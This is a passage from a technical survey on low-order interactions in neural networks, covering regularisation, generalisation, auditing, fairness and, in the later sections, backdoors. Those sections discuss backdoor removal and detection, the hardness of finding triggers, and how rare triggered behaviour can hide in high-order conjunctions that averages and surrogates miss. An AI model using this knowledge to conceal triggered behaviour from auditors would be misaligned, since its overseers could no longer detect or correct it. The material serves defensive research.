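The low setting fitted the training data less closely but had a smaller gap between training and test loss. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, adding the gap to the training loss gives test losses of 0.48, 0.58 and 0.77 for the low, normal and high settings. The low setting also had the lowest test loss in the other three combinations of image network and dataset.

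However, Deng and colleagues report that final test accuracies on the tabular data were close in all settings. Test loss can fall without any gain in accuracy if a network becomes less confident in its wrong answers. The suppressing loss rewards uncertainty, so some of the improvement in test loss may come from this lower confidence.

The robustness test measured accuracy on inputs with small changes chosen to cause errors. Compared with normal training, the low setting raised this accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, and the high setting lowered it by 5 to 37 points. Normal training was therefore already close to the low setting in robustness.

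They also found that image networks trained with the high setting were much more accurate when the centre of a picture was visible than when randomly chosen regions were. With the low setting there was little difference. They conclude that the high setting helps a network use the overall structure of an image. But if the high setting trains the network to be unsure when random parts are missing, as suggested above, its low accuracy on randomly masked images is just a direct result of the loss.

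### Mean order and model size

Mean order also changes with a network's size. Demyanenko and colleagues found that it peaks at about the same size as test error does in double descent, where test error falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows. Both peaks appeared in a two-layer network trained on handwritten digits with 20% of the labels randomised, and in ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% randomised. In a network with a frozen first layer, the peak in mean order was easy to see even with correct labels.

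Robustness was lowest where mean order was highest. Demyanenko and colleagues measured robustness by counting how many randomly chosen pixels they had to flip in sign before a correct classification changed. They call this robustness to adversarial attacks, but random flips are a much milder test than changes chosen by an attacker. The result is partly expected, because mean order is also calculated from the effect of flipping single input values, though on random inputs instead of images.

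Penalising large weights reduced the peaks in both test error and mean order, but the lowest mean order did not give the lowest test error. In the theoretical model, each label is the sign of a weighted sum, and the sum itself has a mean order of 1. With the penalty that minimised test error at each network size, test error fell steadily as the network grew, but mean order still rose to a peak before falling towards 1. A much stronger penalty increased test error.

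They attribute this to the nonlinear frozen first layer, which prevents a network of moderate size from reproducing the weighted sum exactly. The mismatch acts like noise, and the network fits the data better if it has some extra sensitivity. They warn that "blind minimization" of mean order is incompatible with good generalisation.

### When a network needs higher orders

In *A Scalable Walsh-Hadamard Regularizer to Overcome the Low-Degree Spectral Bias*, Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2023) changed training in the opposite direction. They found that networks tend to learn low-degree terms of the Walsh–Hadamard transform (another name for the Fourier expansion of a function with two-valued inputs), and they added a penalty to the training loss that helps networks learn higher-degree ones. According to Pavlov's summary, the low-degree bias had been hurting generalisation. On four datasets,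 networks trained with the penalty generalised significantly better than standard networks and other methods.

These results suggest that lower order is not always better. If the true pattern contains high-order terms, a low-order substitute can fit the training examples and still be wrong on new ones, as in the experiments that held one bit fixed during training.

A related approach favours functions with few terms, whatever their order. *Spectral Regularization Allows Data-frugal Learning over Combinatorial Spaces* (2022) studies this kind of sparsity. One way to encourage it is to penalise the sum of the absolute values of the Fourier coefficients. A parity of ten inputs has a single coefficient of 1, so its penalty is 1. A function with the same variance spread equally over 100 low-order terms has 100 coefficients of 0.1, so its penalty is 10. The parity therefore has the lower penalty,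 despite its much higher order.

With 100 inputs, nobody can compute all 2¹⁰⁰ coefficients at every training step, so a practical version needs a shortcut, such as penalising sums of colliding coefficients like those SPEX uses.

Such penalties may be hard to tune when the correct function is unknown, because Peters and colleagues' reward for high sensitivity worked only in a narrow range of strengths.

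### Does high order cause poor generalisation?

Several studies associate high-order interactions with overfitting. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* finds that average Harsanyi dividends on training and test examples match less well as order increases. It also reports that high-order interactions are stronger in image networks trained with more wrong labels, up to 30%.

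Sampling error might explain the first finding, because the averages cover a limited number of examples and the dividend formula amplifies errors at high orders. Two random halves of the same training set might therefore also match less well at high orders. Comparing them would show how much of the mismatch comes from poor generalisation.

In *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) find that networks add mostly middle-order interactions during overfitting, and few of the highest orders. Pure noise in the outputs would also produce interactions whose total strength is greatest at middle orders, so the added interactions may largely be noise.

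Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, find that high-order interactions appear on only a few examples, and that many of them push the output in opposite directions and largely cancel. Networks with different random weights in their early layers develop these interactions on completely different examples, even when their overall performance is similar. If certain examples required a high-order rule, we would expect more overlap between networks. The lack of overlap suggests that the networks are memorising examples in ways that depend on their starting weights.

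Memorisation can produce high-order terms that cause almost no errors on new data. Suppose a network follows a low-order rule on strings of n bits but memorises one wrongly labelled string, leaving its output on every other string unchanged. The correction is a conjunction of all n bits, with a mean order of about n/2. It adds almost no error because it affects only one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs. Fitting the same wrong label with a low-order term would change the output on many other strings.

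High order can still contribute to overfitting because there are so many possible high-order terms. The dropout experiment used 1,500 examples with 25 inputs and random labels. A least-squares fit to random labels explains a share of their variance roughly equal to the number of terms divided by the number of examples. The 25 single-input terms would therefore explain under 2%, and the 300 pairs about 20%. The 2,300 triples outnumber the examples, so they could fit all the labels exactly. Restricting a network to low orders removes most of these opportunities to fit noise, but so does restricting it to a few terms of any order.

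A correctly learned parity function has the highest possible order and gives the right answer on every input, so order alone does not determine whether a network generalises. Deng and colleagues' losses come closest to a causal test because they change the interactions directly, but they also change the network's confidence.

### The price of a limit, and language models

How much a strict limit hurts performance depends on how much of the correct function's spectral weight lies above the limit. A parity of ten inputs has all its weight at order ten, so a limit of nine removes everything useful.

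Based on the surrogate fits by Kang and colleagues, limiting interactions to order 2 would remove little of the variance in DistilBERT's output on short film reviews, but over a third of the variance in Llama 3.2 3B's output on the shorter Wikipedia questions. The effect on Llama's answers is unknown, because some of that variance may be jitter that could be removed without harm.

Studies of large language models have measured high-order interactions without trying to limit them. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* tracks interactions during fine-tuning, further training that adapts a model to a particular use. Fine-tuning removes noisy interactions only very early, for example in the first 1,000 steps, and then mainly adds overfitted ones, which tend to have higher order. Stopping earlier might avoid some of these, but would not prevent the model from using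 high-order interactions it already has.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) finds that slightly rewording a prompt template changes high-order interactions most and low-order ones least. A low-order model might therefore be more consistent across such rewordings. But if the study uses dividends to measure order, part of the difference could arise because dividends amplify small changes in output.

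No published study appears to have trained a large language model with a loss designed to limit interaction order. Developers have trained language models such as BERT with dropout, but they applied it mostly to hidden units, which does not directly limit interactions among words. Even Deng and colleagues' simplest setting, the low one, requires an extra run on a masked input for each training example, which would roughly double the computation needed for training.

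Limiting the order of interactions in each pass through a language model would leave the order of its final answer almost unrestricted if the model can write out intermediate steps. For example, the model could find the parity of a long string of bits by writing down a running parity and updating it one bit at a time. Each update combines only two bits, but the final parity depends on an interaction among all the bits in the string.

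## Does low-order structure make a model easier to audit?

Low-order structure can make a model easier to audit, but it helps much more when the model's decisions have low degree than when only its scores do. Suppose a model has two-valued inputs and answers yes or no, and its answers have degree 3. Then at most 12 inputs affect the answers, even if the model has a million inputs. An auditor who has found those inputs can test every combination of them in at most 4,096 runs. Measurements on trained networks support a weaker claim, because they mostly concern scores, such as logits, and show most but not all of the variance at low orders.

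### Low-degree decisions depend on few inputs

Nisan and Szegedy proved in 1994 that a function with outputs +1 and −1 and degree d depends on at most

d · 2^(d−1)

inputs. Wellens (2019), in *A tighter bound on the number of relevant variables*, outlines their proof, which is short. Average sensitivity equals Σ |S| f̂(S)². The squared coefficients add up to 1 and no set has more than d members, so the average sensitivity is at most d. Now take any input xᵢ that matters. Its derivative Dᵢf is a polynomial of degree at most d − 1 that is not zero everywhere, and such a polynomial is non-zero on at least 1/2^(d−1) of all inputs. Each input that matters therefore adds at least 1/2^(d−1) to a total of at most d, which leaves room for d · 2^(d−1) of them.

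This gives 12 inputs at degree 3, 80 at degree 5 and 5,120 at degree 10. Wellens improves the bound to 4.394 · 2^d, which lowers the degree-10 figure to 4,499. Any such bound must grow exponentially, because *An Asymptotically Tight Bound on the Number of Relevant Variables* (2018) constructs functions of degree d that depend on 3 · 2^(d−1) − 2 inputs, or 1,534 at degree 10.

The theorem applies only to functions with two-valued outputs. For example, a score that adds up 1,001 separate word effects has degree 1 but depends on all 1,001 words. If the effects are equal, the sign of the score also depends on every word, but the sign has a very high degree.

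The bound also requires two-valued inputs. *An upper bound on the number of relevant variables* (Valyuzhenich, 2026) shows that when inputs have q possible values, the largest possible number of relevant inputs for a function of degree d grows roughly like q^(d−1) for large q. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and uses the first token to choose which of 50,000 later positions to read. Its answer has degree 2 but depends on 50,001 inputs. Masking makes every input two-valued, but the results then cover only one text at a time.

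### Recovering the whole function

An auditor can also recover a low-degree decision exactly from queries, because its Fourier coefficients can take only a few values. The coefficient f̂(S) is the sum of d(T)/2^|T| over the sets T that contain S, where d(T) is a Harsanyi dividend. The dividend of a non-empty set adds and subtracts an even number of outputs, each +1 or −1, so it is an even whole number. If the decision has degree d, no set with more than d members has a non-zero dividend. Every coefficient is therefore a multiple of 2/2^d (the empty set's dividend is ±1, which is also a multiple of 2/2^d when d ≥ 1).

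At degree 3, each non-zero coefficient is at least ¼ in absolute value, and since the squares add up to 1, there are at most 16 of them. The Goldreich–Levin search easily finds coefficients this large. If the auditor then estimates each one to within less than ⅛, rounding to the nearest multiple of ¼ gives its exact value. Together, these coefficients describe the model's decision on every input.

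All of this fails if the degree is only approximately low. Take a classifier that copies x₁, except that it reverses its answer when 20 other inputs are all +1. It has degree 21 and depends on 21 inputs, but it differs from x₁ on only about one in a million input combinations, and 99.9996% of its spectral weight is at order 1. An auditor who assumed degree 1 would estimate the coefficient of x₁, round it to 1 and wrongly conclude that no other input matters.

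Queries alone can't rule out high-order interactions. Changing a low-degree function's answer on just one of its 2ⁿ inputs raises its degree to n, and an auditor would notice only by querying that input. To know that a model has exactly low degree, someone has to inspect its internals or build it to have low degree.

### Models built to be low-order

A generalised additive model is a sum of functions of one input each, often with some functions of two inputs. An auditor can plot each single-input function as a curve and each pair function as a coloured grid, and together these plots fully describe how the model computes its score.

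Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan (2022), in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*, build such models from polynomials. A separate weight for each product of two inputs would take about n² weights. They use weighted sums of the inputs instead and square them:

pair terms = λ₁(u₁·x)² + λ₂(u₂·x)² + … + λᵣ(uᵣ·x)²

Squaring a weighted sum of n inputs produces every pairwise product, so r sums need only about rn weights. Cubing weighted sums adds the three-way products. In a second version, a small neural network first transforms each input separately, which leaves the interaction order unchanged.

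The table compares the best models of each order in their tests with an ordinary deep network.

| Task | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices (error, lower is better) | 0.559 | 0.491 | 0.487 | 0.501 |
| FICO credit data (ranking score, higher is better) | 0.799 | 0.801 | 0.802 | 0.794 |
| Newsgroup topics (accuracy) | 82.4% | 84.7% | 85.2% | 84.9% |
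| Forest cover type (accuracy) | 73.9% | 77.7% | 88.6% | 96.9% |

On the first three tasks, pairwise models match or nearly match the deep network, so a developer would lose almost no performance by choosing the model that is easier to inspect. On forest cover, the pairwise model is 19 percentage points behind the deep network, and a model with triples is still 8 points behind. The forest data have only 54 inputs, so a large number of inputs doesn't explain the need for high orders.

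A low order also doesn't guarantee that people can interpret the model. The newsgroup task has 146,016 inputs, which form 10.7 billion pairs. The squared sums allow the pairs' weights to be stored in little memory, but each weight is a mixture of all r sums. Dubey and colleagues regard additive models as no longer interpretable beyond pairs.

### Fairness and robustness

Many audits ask about average behaviour. Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2024), in *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, run a Goldreich–Levin search on a classifier and use the large coefficients it finds to estimate three properties:

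- robustness, measured by the chance that the answer changes when each input may flip at random;
- individual fairness, measured in the same way but with only a limited number of inputs allowed to flip, so that the two versions describe similar people;
- group fairness, measured by the difference between two groups in how often they receive a yes.

Robustness follows from noise stability. For outputs of +1 and −1, the chance that the answer changes is

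(1 − Σ ρ^|S| f̂(S)²) / 2

(Ajarra and colleagues give the sum itself as this chance. That must be a slip, because at ρ = 1 no input flips, yet the sum is 1.) Group fairness is simpler still, because if the inputs are independent fair coins, the gap between the groups is the absolute value of a single coefficient, the one for the input that records a person's group.

Both calculations work even if the classifier has high order. An auditor can estimate the chance of a changed answer by flipping inputs at random in 1,000 cases, and the standard error is at most 0.016 whether the classifier returns a single input or the parity of hundreds. The auditor can estimate the group gap by sampling just as easily.

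Ajarra and colleagues report that their method beats random sampling, but the comparison is hard to trust. With 1,000 samples from a classifier trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, their method's error for robustness at ρ = 0.3 was 0.078, compared with 0.333 for random sampling. An error of 0.333 is too large to be sampling error, so the baseline was probably estimating a different quantity. For group fairness, their method had the lower error in all nine combinations of dataset and model. But for two of the three types of model, the table gives identical errors on two different datasets, which looks like a copying mistake.

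Coefficients have a practical advantage over separate samples. Once an auditor has found the large ones, they give the robustness at every noise level and show which inputs are responsible. This works well when a few coefficients hold most of the weight, as they do for decisions of low degree.

Ajarra and colleagues also prove that auditing a surrogate instead of the model can misestimate the group gap. The error can be as large as the share of people on whom the two disagree, divided by the share who belong to the smaller group. If a surrogate disagrees with the model on 2% of people and the smaller group is 5% of the population, the estimated gap can be wrong by 40 percentage points, because all the disagreements may fall within that group. A low-order surrogate can therefore match the model closely on average and still lead an auditor to the wrong conclusion about discrimination.

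### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model misbehave on inputs an attacker chooses. In theory, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that a model's buyer can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

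The buyer has a suspect model and a modest supply of correctly labelled examples from a trusted source, and proceeds as follows:

1. Run the Goldreich–Levin search on the suspect model to list the sets of inputs with large Fourier coefficients.
2. Throw away the suspect model's values for those coefficients. Estimate each one afresh as the average of y·χ_S(x) over the trusted examples, where y is the correct label.
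3. Use the sum of these terms as the new model.

Everything in the new model except the list comes from trusted data, so the proof has to show that the list is the same whatever the attacker did. Let h be a function whose non-zero coefficients are all at least τ in size, and suppose that h and the suspect model f each differ from the correct labels by at most τ/6 in root-mean-square terms. Then f and h differ by at most τ/3, and by Parseval's identity no single coefficient can differ by more than that. A set whose coefficient is zero in h therefore has a coefficient of at most τ/3 in size in f, and every other set has one of at least 2τ/3. A cut-off of τ/2 separates the two groups, so the list contains exactly the sets that h uses.

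This can take far less computation than training a new model. Suppose there are 1,024 inputs and the correct labels have degree 10. Fitting every possible term to random examples would involve more than 10²³ sets of ten inputs, but at most 262,144 coefficients can be non-zero. Querying the suspect model makes these coefficients easier to find because the buyer can choose which inputs to test, which isn't possible with random examples.

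But the theorem's assumptions are severe. For labels of +1 and −1, it requires the suspect model to be wrong on at most a fraction (τ/12)² of inputs. In the example with degree 10, τ is 1/512, so the model may make at most one error per 38 million inputs. Even in the most favourable case, where the labels are a single parity and τ is 1, the limit is 0.7%. Goldwasser and colleagues open their paper with a model that screens tax returns with 90% accuracy, which is too low for the theorem to guarantee that the model can be cleaned.

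The buyer can check the suspect model's accuracy on trusted examples, but checking that the correct labels are close to a function with only large coefficients is usually harder. If they aren't, the method may remove behavior the buyer wants to keep. For example, a medical model might need a warning that applies only to patients with ten particular conditions. The coefficients of that conjunction are tiny, so the cleaned model would lose the warning along with any backdoor.

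The inputs must also be uniformly distributed, which real text and photographs are not. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that no query-based method can beat learning from random examples for every distribution of inputs, because a learner can always treat its own collection of examples as the entire population and look up the answers to its queries there.

They use a different method to correct a single answer when the inputs are continuous and the correct function is close to a polynomial of degree d, where degree counts powers as well as inputs. Along any straight line, such a polynomial depends on only one variable, so d + 1 points determine it. To check the model's answer at x\*, the buyer draws a random line through x\*, queries the model at d + 1 other points on the line, fits a curve to the answers and reads off its value at x\*. Each of these points, taken alone, is distributed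 like an ordinary input, so if an attacker has altered the model's answers on only a few inputs, the points will rarely be among them. The buyer repeats this on many lines and takes the median, which limits the effect of any lines that do include altered points.

This approach needs no trusted examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of inputs. But small errors in the model's answers can grow by a factor of roughly (nd²)^d, where n is the number of inputs and d is the degree. With 100 inputs and degree 3, the factor is about 700 million.

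### Checking each input as it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, consider a defender who sees the model's full description and has to decide whether one particular input is a trigger. They set this up as a game:

1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from an agreed class.
2. Chance picks a trigger x\* from that distribution.
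3. The attacker chooses an altered function from the same class. It must differ from the original at x\*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with x\*, and has to say which.

The trigger is random because an attacker who knew it from the start could choose the two functions so that neither looked more like the original than the other, and the defender would have no chance.

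With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The lowest failure probability the defender can achieve is roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension. Defence is therefore reliable when ε is far below 1 divided by the VC dimension, and unreliable when ε is above that value.

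The defender learns a replacement function from a small random sample of the given function's answers. If the sample has fewer than 1/(5ε) examples, there is at least a four in five chance that it contains none of the inputs where the attacker changed the function. The defender then uses the replacement to predict the answer for the input in question. The defender repeats this process many times, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises an alarm if the result differs from the given function's answer.

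Low order helps here by making the class of possible functions smaller. With 1,000 two-valued variables and no limit on order, the VC dimension is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and the attacker can change the model's decision on a single input undetected. If each decision is the sign of a score of order 3 or less, the VC dimension equals the number of possible terms, about 167 million. The guarantee then covers only changes that affect far less than one input in 167 million. If the decisions themselves have degree 3, the VC dimension is below 490, because each function has at most 16 non-zero coefficients and each coefficient is a multiple of ¼. Defence can then succeed against changes that affect one input in many thousands.

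This general method can take exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues prove that any class with an efficient learning algorithm also has an efficient defence. They give an even faster defence for decision trees with uniformly random inputs, in which the defender runs the tree once and flags the input if it reaches an unusually deep leaf.

Suppose x\* reaches a leaf at depth a in the original tree and at depth b in the altered one. Any input that agrees with x\* on the a + b questions along both paths reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on at least 1/2^(a+b) of all inputs. If the attacker can change the tree's output on at most one input in 2⁴⁰, then a + b must be at least 40. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than 0.1% of inputs reach depth 20 or more. The original leaf is therefore almost certainly shallower than 20, so the altered one is almost certainly deeper than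 20. An alarm at depth 20 will catch almost every trigger and almost never go off by mistake.

A leaf at depth 20 is a conjunction of 20 conditions, so this defence detects answers that rest on an unusually high-order conjunction. Depth is easy to see in a tree but may be hidden in other models. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula that contains a conjunction of almost all its inputs, even though every step in the formula receives each possible combination of values on at least an eighth of random inputs. Monitoring the individual steps for rare events would therefore not reveal the conjunction.

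They prove that no efficient defence exists for general circuits of polynomial size if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. As they acknowledge, ordinary training is unlikely to produce the circuits in that proof. But it could well produce networks that are hard to read even though nobody designed them to be.

### Low-order scores can still hide triggers

An auditor may want to know whether a model has any trigger. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, studies a standard version of this question for ReLU networks. The trigger is a patch, such as a few pixels in a fixed corner of an image, and each pixel can take a limited number of values. The auditor has to decide whether some setting of the patch forces the network to choose a particular class, whatever the rest of the image contains.

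Wurm proves that this problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which means it is as hard as any problem of the form "is there a choice that works against every response?". An auditor who is given a suspected trigger must still rule out exceptions among all possible images to confirm it, which is about as hard as certifying robustness. Without a suspected trigger, the auditor must also find one. No method can solve the whole problem with a polynomial number of robustness checks unless the hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

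Low order does not rule out the hard cases, because the networks in Wurm's proof already have low-order scores. They come from logical formulas made of clauses with three variables each. The score for one class counts the clauses that the input satisfies, so it is a sum of terms that each involve at most three inputs. The other class has a constant score. The problem would be just as hard for an auditor who had a complete and exact list of the interactions, all of order 3 or less.

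The difficulty disappears at order 1, at least with two classes and inputs that can vary independently. The auditor sets each pixel in the patch to the value that most favours the target class and every other pixel to the value that least favours it. If the model still predicts the target class, the patch is a trigger. Otherwise, no trigger exists. Interactions break this method because the best value for one pixel depends on the values of the others.

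Low-degree decisions are also easier to check than low-order scores. A decision of degree 3 depends on at most 12 inputs, so an auditor can try all 4,096 combinations. In Wurm's networks, the last step compares the two scores, which can turn interactions of order 3 into decisions of very high degree.

The theorem describes the worst case, and many networks may be much easier to search. Practical tools look for triggers by trial and error, often letting pixel values vary continuously so that they can follow a gradient. Wurm shows that searching this way can produce false alarms. In a small example, the continuous search finds a trigger in a clean network by using a value halfway between the only two the pixel can take.

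### Too many terms, or terms that mean little

Limiting the order still leaves far more interactions than anyone could read. A model with 1,000 inputs has about 167 million possible terms of order 3 or less, and reading them at one per second would take more than five years. Sparsity makes the list short, but a low-order function need not be sparse. ProxySPEX needed only about 200 terms for a film review, but each review needs its own list.

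The number of interactions to list also depends on the measure. A conjunction has a single nonzero Harsanyi dividend but many nonzero Fourier coefficients, and the reverse is true for a parity, so an auditor has to guess what kind of rule the model uses before choosing a measure.

Even a term that makes sense to a person may explain little beyond one prompt. Kang and colleagues examined GPT-4o mini's wrong answer to the altered trolley problem and found an interaction among words that recall the original problem. That is a plausible reason for the mistake, but it would give an auditor very little help in predicting the model's behaviour on a different puzzle.

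### Which audits gain?

Low-order structure helps most when an auditor wants to explain a particular decision in terms of a few meaningful parts. A surrogate with only single parts and pairs would do this well for DistilBERT on short film reviews, but much less well for Llama on Wikipedia questions. Low-order structure also makes cleaning and monitoring easier in theory, but the proofs assume uniform inputs or random triggers, and nobody has shown that the results hold for a large language model.

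Low-order structure helps little in auditing average rates, because random sampling already estimates how often a model gives a certain answer, whatever the order of its interactions. For an auditor who must guarantee that no trigger exists, it helps a great deal if the model's decisions have exactly low degree, but finding that most of a score's variance is at low orders adds almost nothing. Researchers have the second kind of result for trained networks, and it is least informative about the inputs that could be triggers.

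## Could rare behaviour sit in high-order terms?

A behaviour that occurs on one input in a million has almost no effect on an average, but it can still happen often. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million behaviour would occur about 2,500 times a day.

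Rare behaviour can sit in high-order terms, and it must if every input is a fair coin flip. But if some input values are rare, a single one can produce rare behaviour at order 1.

### With fair bits, rarity requires high degree

If a function of n bits has degree d and is not zero everywhere, it is non-zero on at least a fraction 2^(−d) of all n-bit strings. Nisan and Szegedy use this fact to prove their limit on the number of relevant inputs. *Low-Degree Testing Over Boolean Slices* (2026) lists sources for it from 1922 to 1980.

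O'Donnell leaves the proof as an exercise, with a hint to use induction on the number of inputs. With no inputs, the function is a non-zero constant and the claim is true. Otherwise, write f = g + xₙh, where neither g nor h contains xₙ. Setting xₙ to +1 gives g + h, and setting it to −1 gives g − h. Both are functions of n − 1 inputs with degree at most d.

- If neither is zero everywhere, each is non-zero on at least 2^(−d) of its inputs, so f is too.
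- If one is zero everywhere, say g − h, then g = h and the other equals 2h. Since xₙh has degree at most d, h has degree at most d − 1, so 2h is non-zero on at least 2^(−(d−1)) of its inputs. Those inputs make up half of the total, which again gives 2^(−d).

The conjunction of d bits meets this bound exactly.

If two models' outputs both have degree at most d, so does their difference. Two such models that differ anywhere must therefore differ on at least a fraction 2^(−d) of all inputs. The chance that N random tests all miss the difference is at most (1 − 2^(−d))^N, so about 3 · 2^d tests are enough to detect it with at least 95% probability.

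| Maximum degree of both models | Smallest possible share of inputs where they differ | Random tests for a 95% chance of finding a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 95 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | about 3,100 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 3.1 million |
| 30 | 1 in 1.07 billion | 3.2 billion |

If two models differ on fewer than one input in a million, at least one of them must therefore have degree 20 or more. But high degree doesn't imply that a difference is rare. The parity of 20 bits has degree 20, yet it is −1 on half of all inputs, so a few tests would distinguish it from a constant.

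The bound applies to whichever function defines the behaviour, and a decision can have a much higher degree than the score behind it. If a model adds up 20 inputs, each +1 or −1, and acts only when the sum is above 19, the action is a conjunction of all 20 inputs. An auditor who recorded only whether the model acted would almost certainly never see it act, but one who measured the sum and knew the cut-off could predict the action without seeing it. This is a good reason to measure logits as well as decisions when looking for rare behaviour.

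### Why averages miss it

As an earlier example showed, a surrogate can miss a ten-word conjunction and still have a high R². A conjunction of 20 fair bits is a thousand times rarer. It has 1,048,576 Fourier coefficients, each of size 2^(−20), so their squares add up to 2^(−20). If the conjunction adds three standard deviations to a model's output whenever it holds, a surrogate that misses only the conjunction still has an R² of 0.99999.

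The conjunction hardly changes mean order either, raising it by less than 0.0001, while Hahn and colleagues' two estimates for ResNet-101 differed by 0.15. The hierarchy that Butler and colleagues found doesn't help, because each of the conjunction's lower-order terms is as small as its order-20 term. Its terms up to order 5 together hold only 2% of its squared weight.

A better choice of Fourier terms would not solve the problem. In another exercise, O'Donnell gives an uncertainty principle: a function that is non-zero on a share p of inputs has at least 1/p non-zero Fourier coefficients. To see why, let M be the number of non-zero coefficients and m the average of |f|. Each coefficient is an average of f times +1 or −1, so its size is at most m. Parseval's identity then gives

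average of f² ≤ M · m²

Since f is zero outside a share p of the inputs, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

m² ≤ p · average of f²

Combining the two gives M · p ≥ 1. A change that affects one input in a million therefore needs at least a million Fourier terms to describe it exactly, while ProxySPEX keeps about 200.

### The choice of masks decides what a measurement finds

Suppose an auditor has a 100-word text that contains all 20 trigger words, and the model misbehaves on it. Masking half the words at random would almost never leave all 20 in place. Masking fewer words would be much more likely to do so.

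If each word stays with probability p, the chance that a conjunction of k words survives is pᵏ. Its mean order is

k(1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ)

For k = 3, this is the formula 3/(1 + p + p²) from the earlier example.

| Share of words masked | Chance that all 20 trigger words remain | Mean order of the conjunction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,048,576 | 10.0 |
| 20% | 1.2% | 4.0 |
| 10% | 12% | 2.3 |
| 5% | 36% | 1.6 |
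| 1% | 82% | 1.1 |

With 5% of the words masked, the conjunction is easy to detect and looks mostly first-order. The measured order can change with the masking rate even when the model stays the same, so a reported order means little without that rate.

The simplest test is to remove one word at a time, which takes 101 runs, including one on the original text. Removing any of the 20 trigger words stops the behaviour, and removing any of the other 80 changes nothing. Twenty separate effects could also produce these results, so the auditor can check by removing two trigger words together. Separate effects would double the drop, but in a conjunction the drop is the same as for one word. Testing every pair of the 20 words takes another 190 runs.

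Light masking can also miss some behaviours. Suppose a behaviour appears only when five particular words are all absent. Masking half the words removes all five in about one mask out of 32, but masking 5% does so only about three times in ten million. Removing one word at a time also fails if either of two words is enough to trigger the behaviour, because the other word remains. An auditor therefore needs to test several masking rates.

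All these tests start from a text that contains the trigger. The defender in Christiano and colleagues' game has such an input, but an auditor usually doesn't, and masking can't add the trigger to a text that lacks it.

### One rare word is enough

Words are not fair coins. Suppose the inputs are still independent, but each of an input's two values has probability at least λ, where λ may be much smaller than ½. The same induction proof works. When one of the two halves is zero everywhere, xₙ takes the other value with probability at least λ, so the bound becomes

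λ · λ^(d−1) = λ^d

For a behaviour that occurs on one input in a million, this gives the following minimum degrees.

| Probability of the rarer value of each input | Minimum degree of a one-in-a-million behaviour |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 20 |
| 1 in 10 | 6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

If a model misbehaves whenever one very rare word appears in its input, that behaviour has order 1. Averages still miss it because the term's variance is only about one millionth. So a limit on interaction order doesn't protect against rare behaviour unless we also know how rare the input values are.

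Some masking schemes keep a fixed number of parts, so the parts are not masked independently. *A Near-Optimal Polynomial Distance Lemma Over Boolean Slices* (2025) proves a similar bound for these schemes. If exactly k of n parts remain, and t is the smaller of k and n − k, then a non-zero function of degree d is non-zero on at least about a (t/n)^d share of the possible masks, provided n is large and t is at least d. Keeping exactly half the parts therefore gives nearly the same guarantee as independent fair masking.

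The two kinds of rarity need different tests. To find a single rare word, an auditor can insert every token in the vocabulary, one at a time. With 50,000 tokens and 100 sample texts, that takes 5 million runs if each token goes in one position. But there are 1.25 billion pairs of tokens, so testing combinations soon becomes impractical. Inserting single tokens also won't find a trigger that requires 20 common words together, since each word is harmless alone and an ordinary text may already contain several of them. To find that trigger without trying every combination, the auditor needs some sign that a text is getting closer to it.

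### Estimating the chance of a rare output

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how to estimate probabilities too small for direct sampling. They estimated how often a particular token would be a model's top prediction, using three small transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text in which each token is independent of the others.

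For each kind of text, they chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. They limited each estimation method to about 65,000 model runs, too few for most of the targets to appear even once in direct sampling.

Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the target. Both use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that favours the target and weights each one to correct for this. One scores each token separately by its average effect on the target's logit. The other changes one token at a time but uses the logit for the whole input, so it can account for interactions between tokens.

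A third method splits the network's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, treats those parts as independent, and recombines parts from different inputs. This turns 65,000 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The table shows the average loss for each method, where lower is better.

| Model | Best constant guess | Recombined activations | Tokens scored separately | Tokens allowed to interact |
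|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Even the best result for the four-layer model has large errors. An estimate 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high would have the same loss, 1.48.

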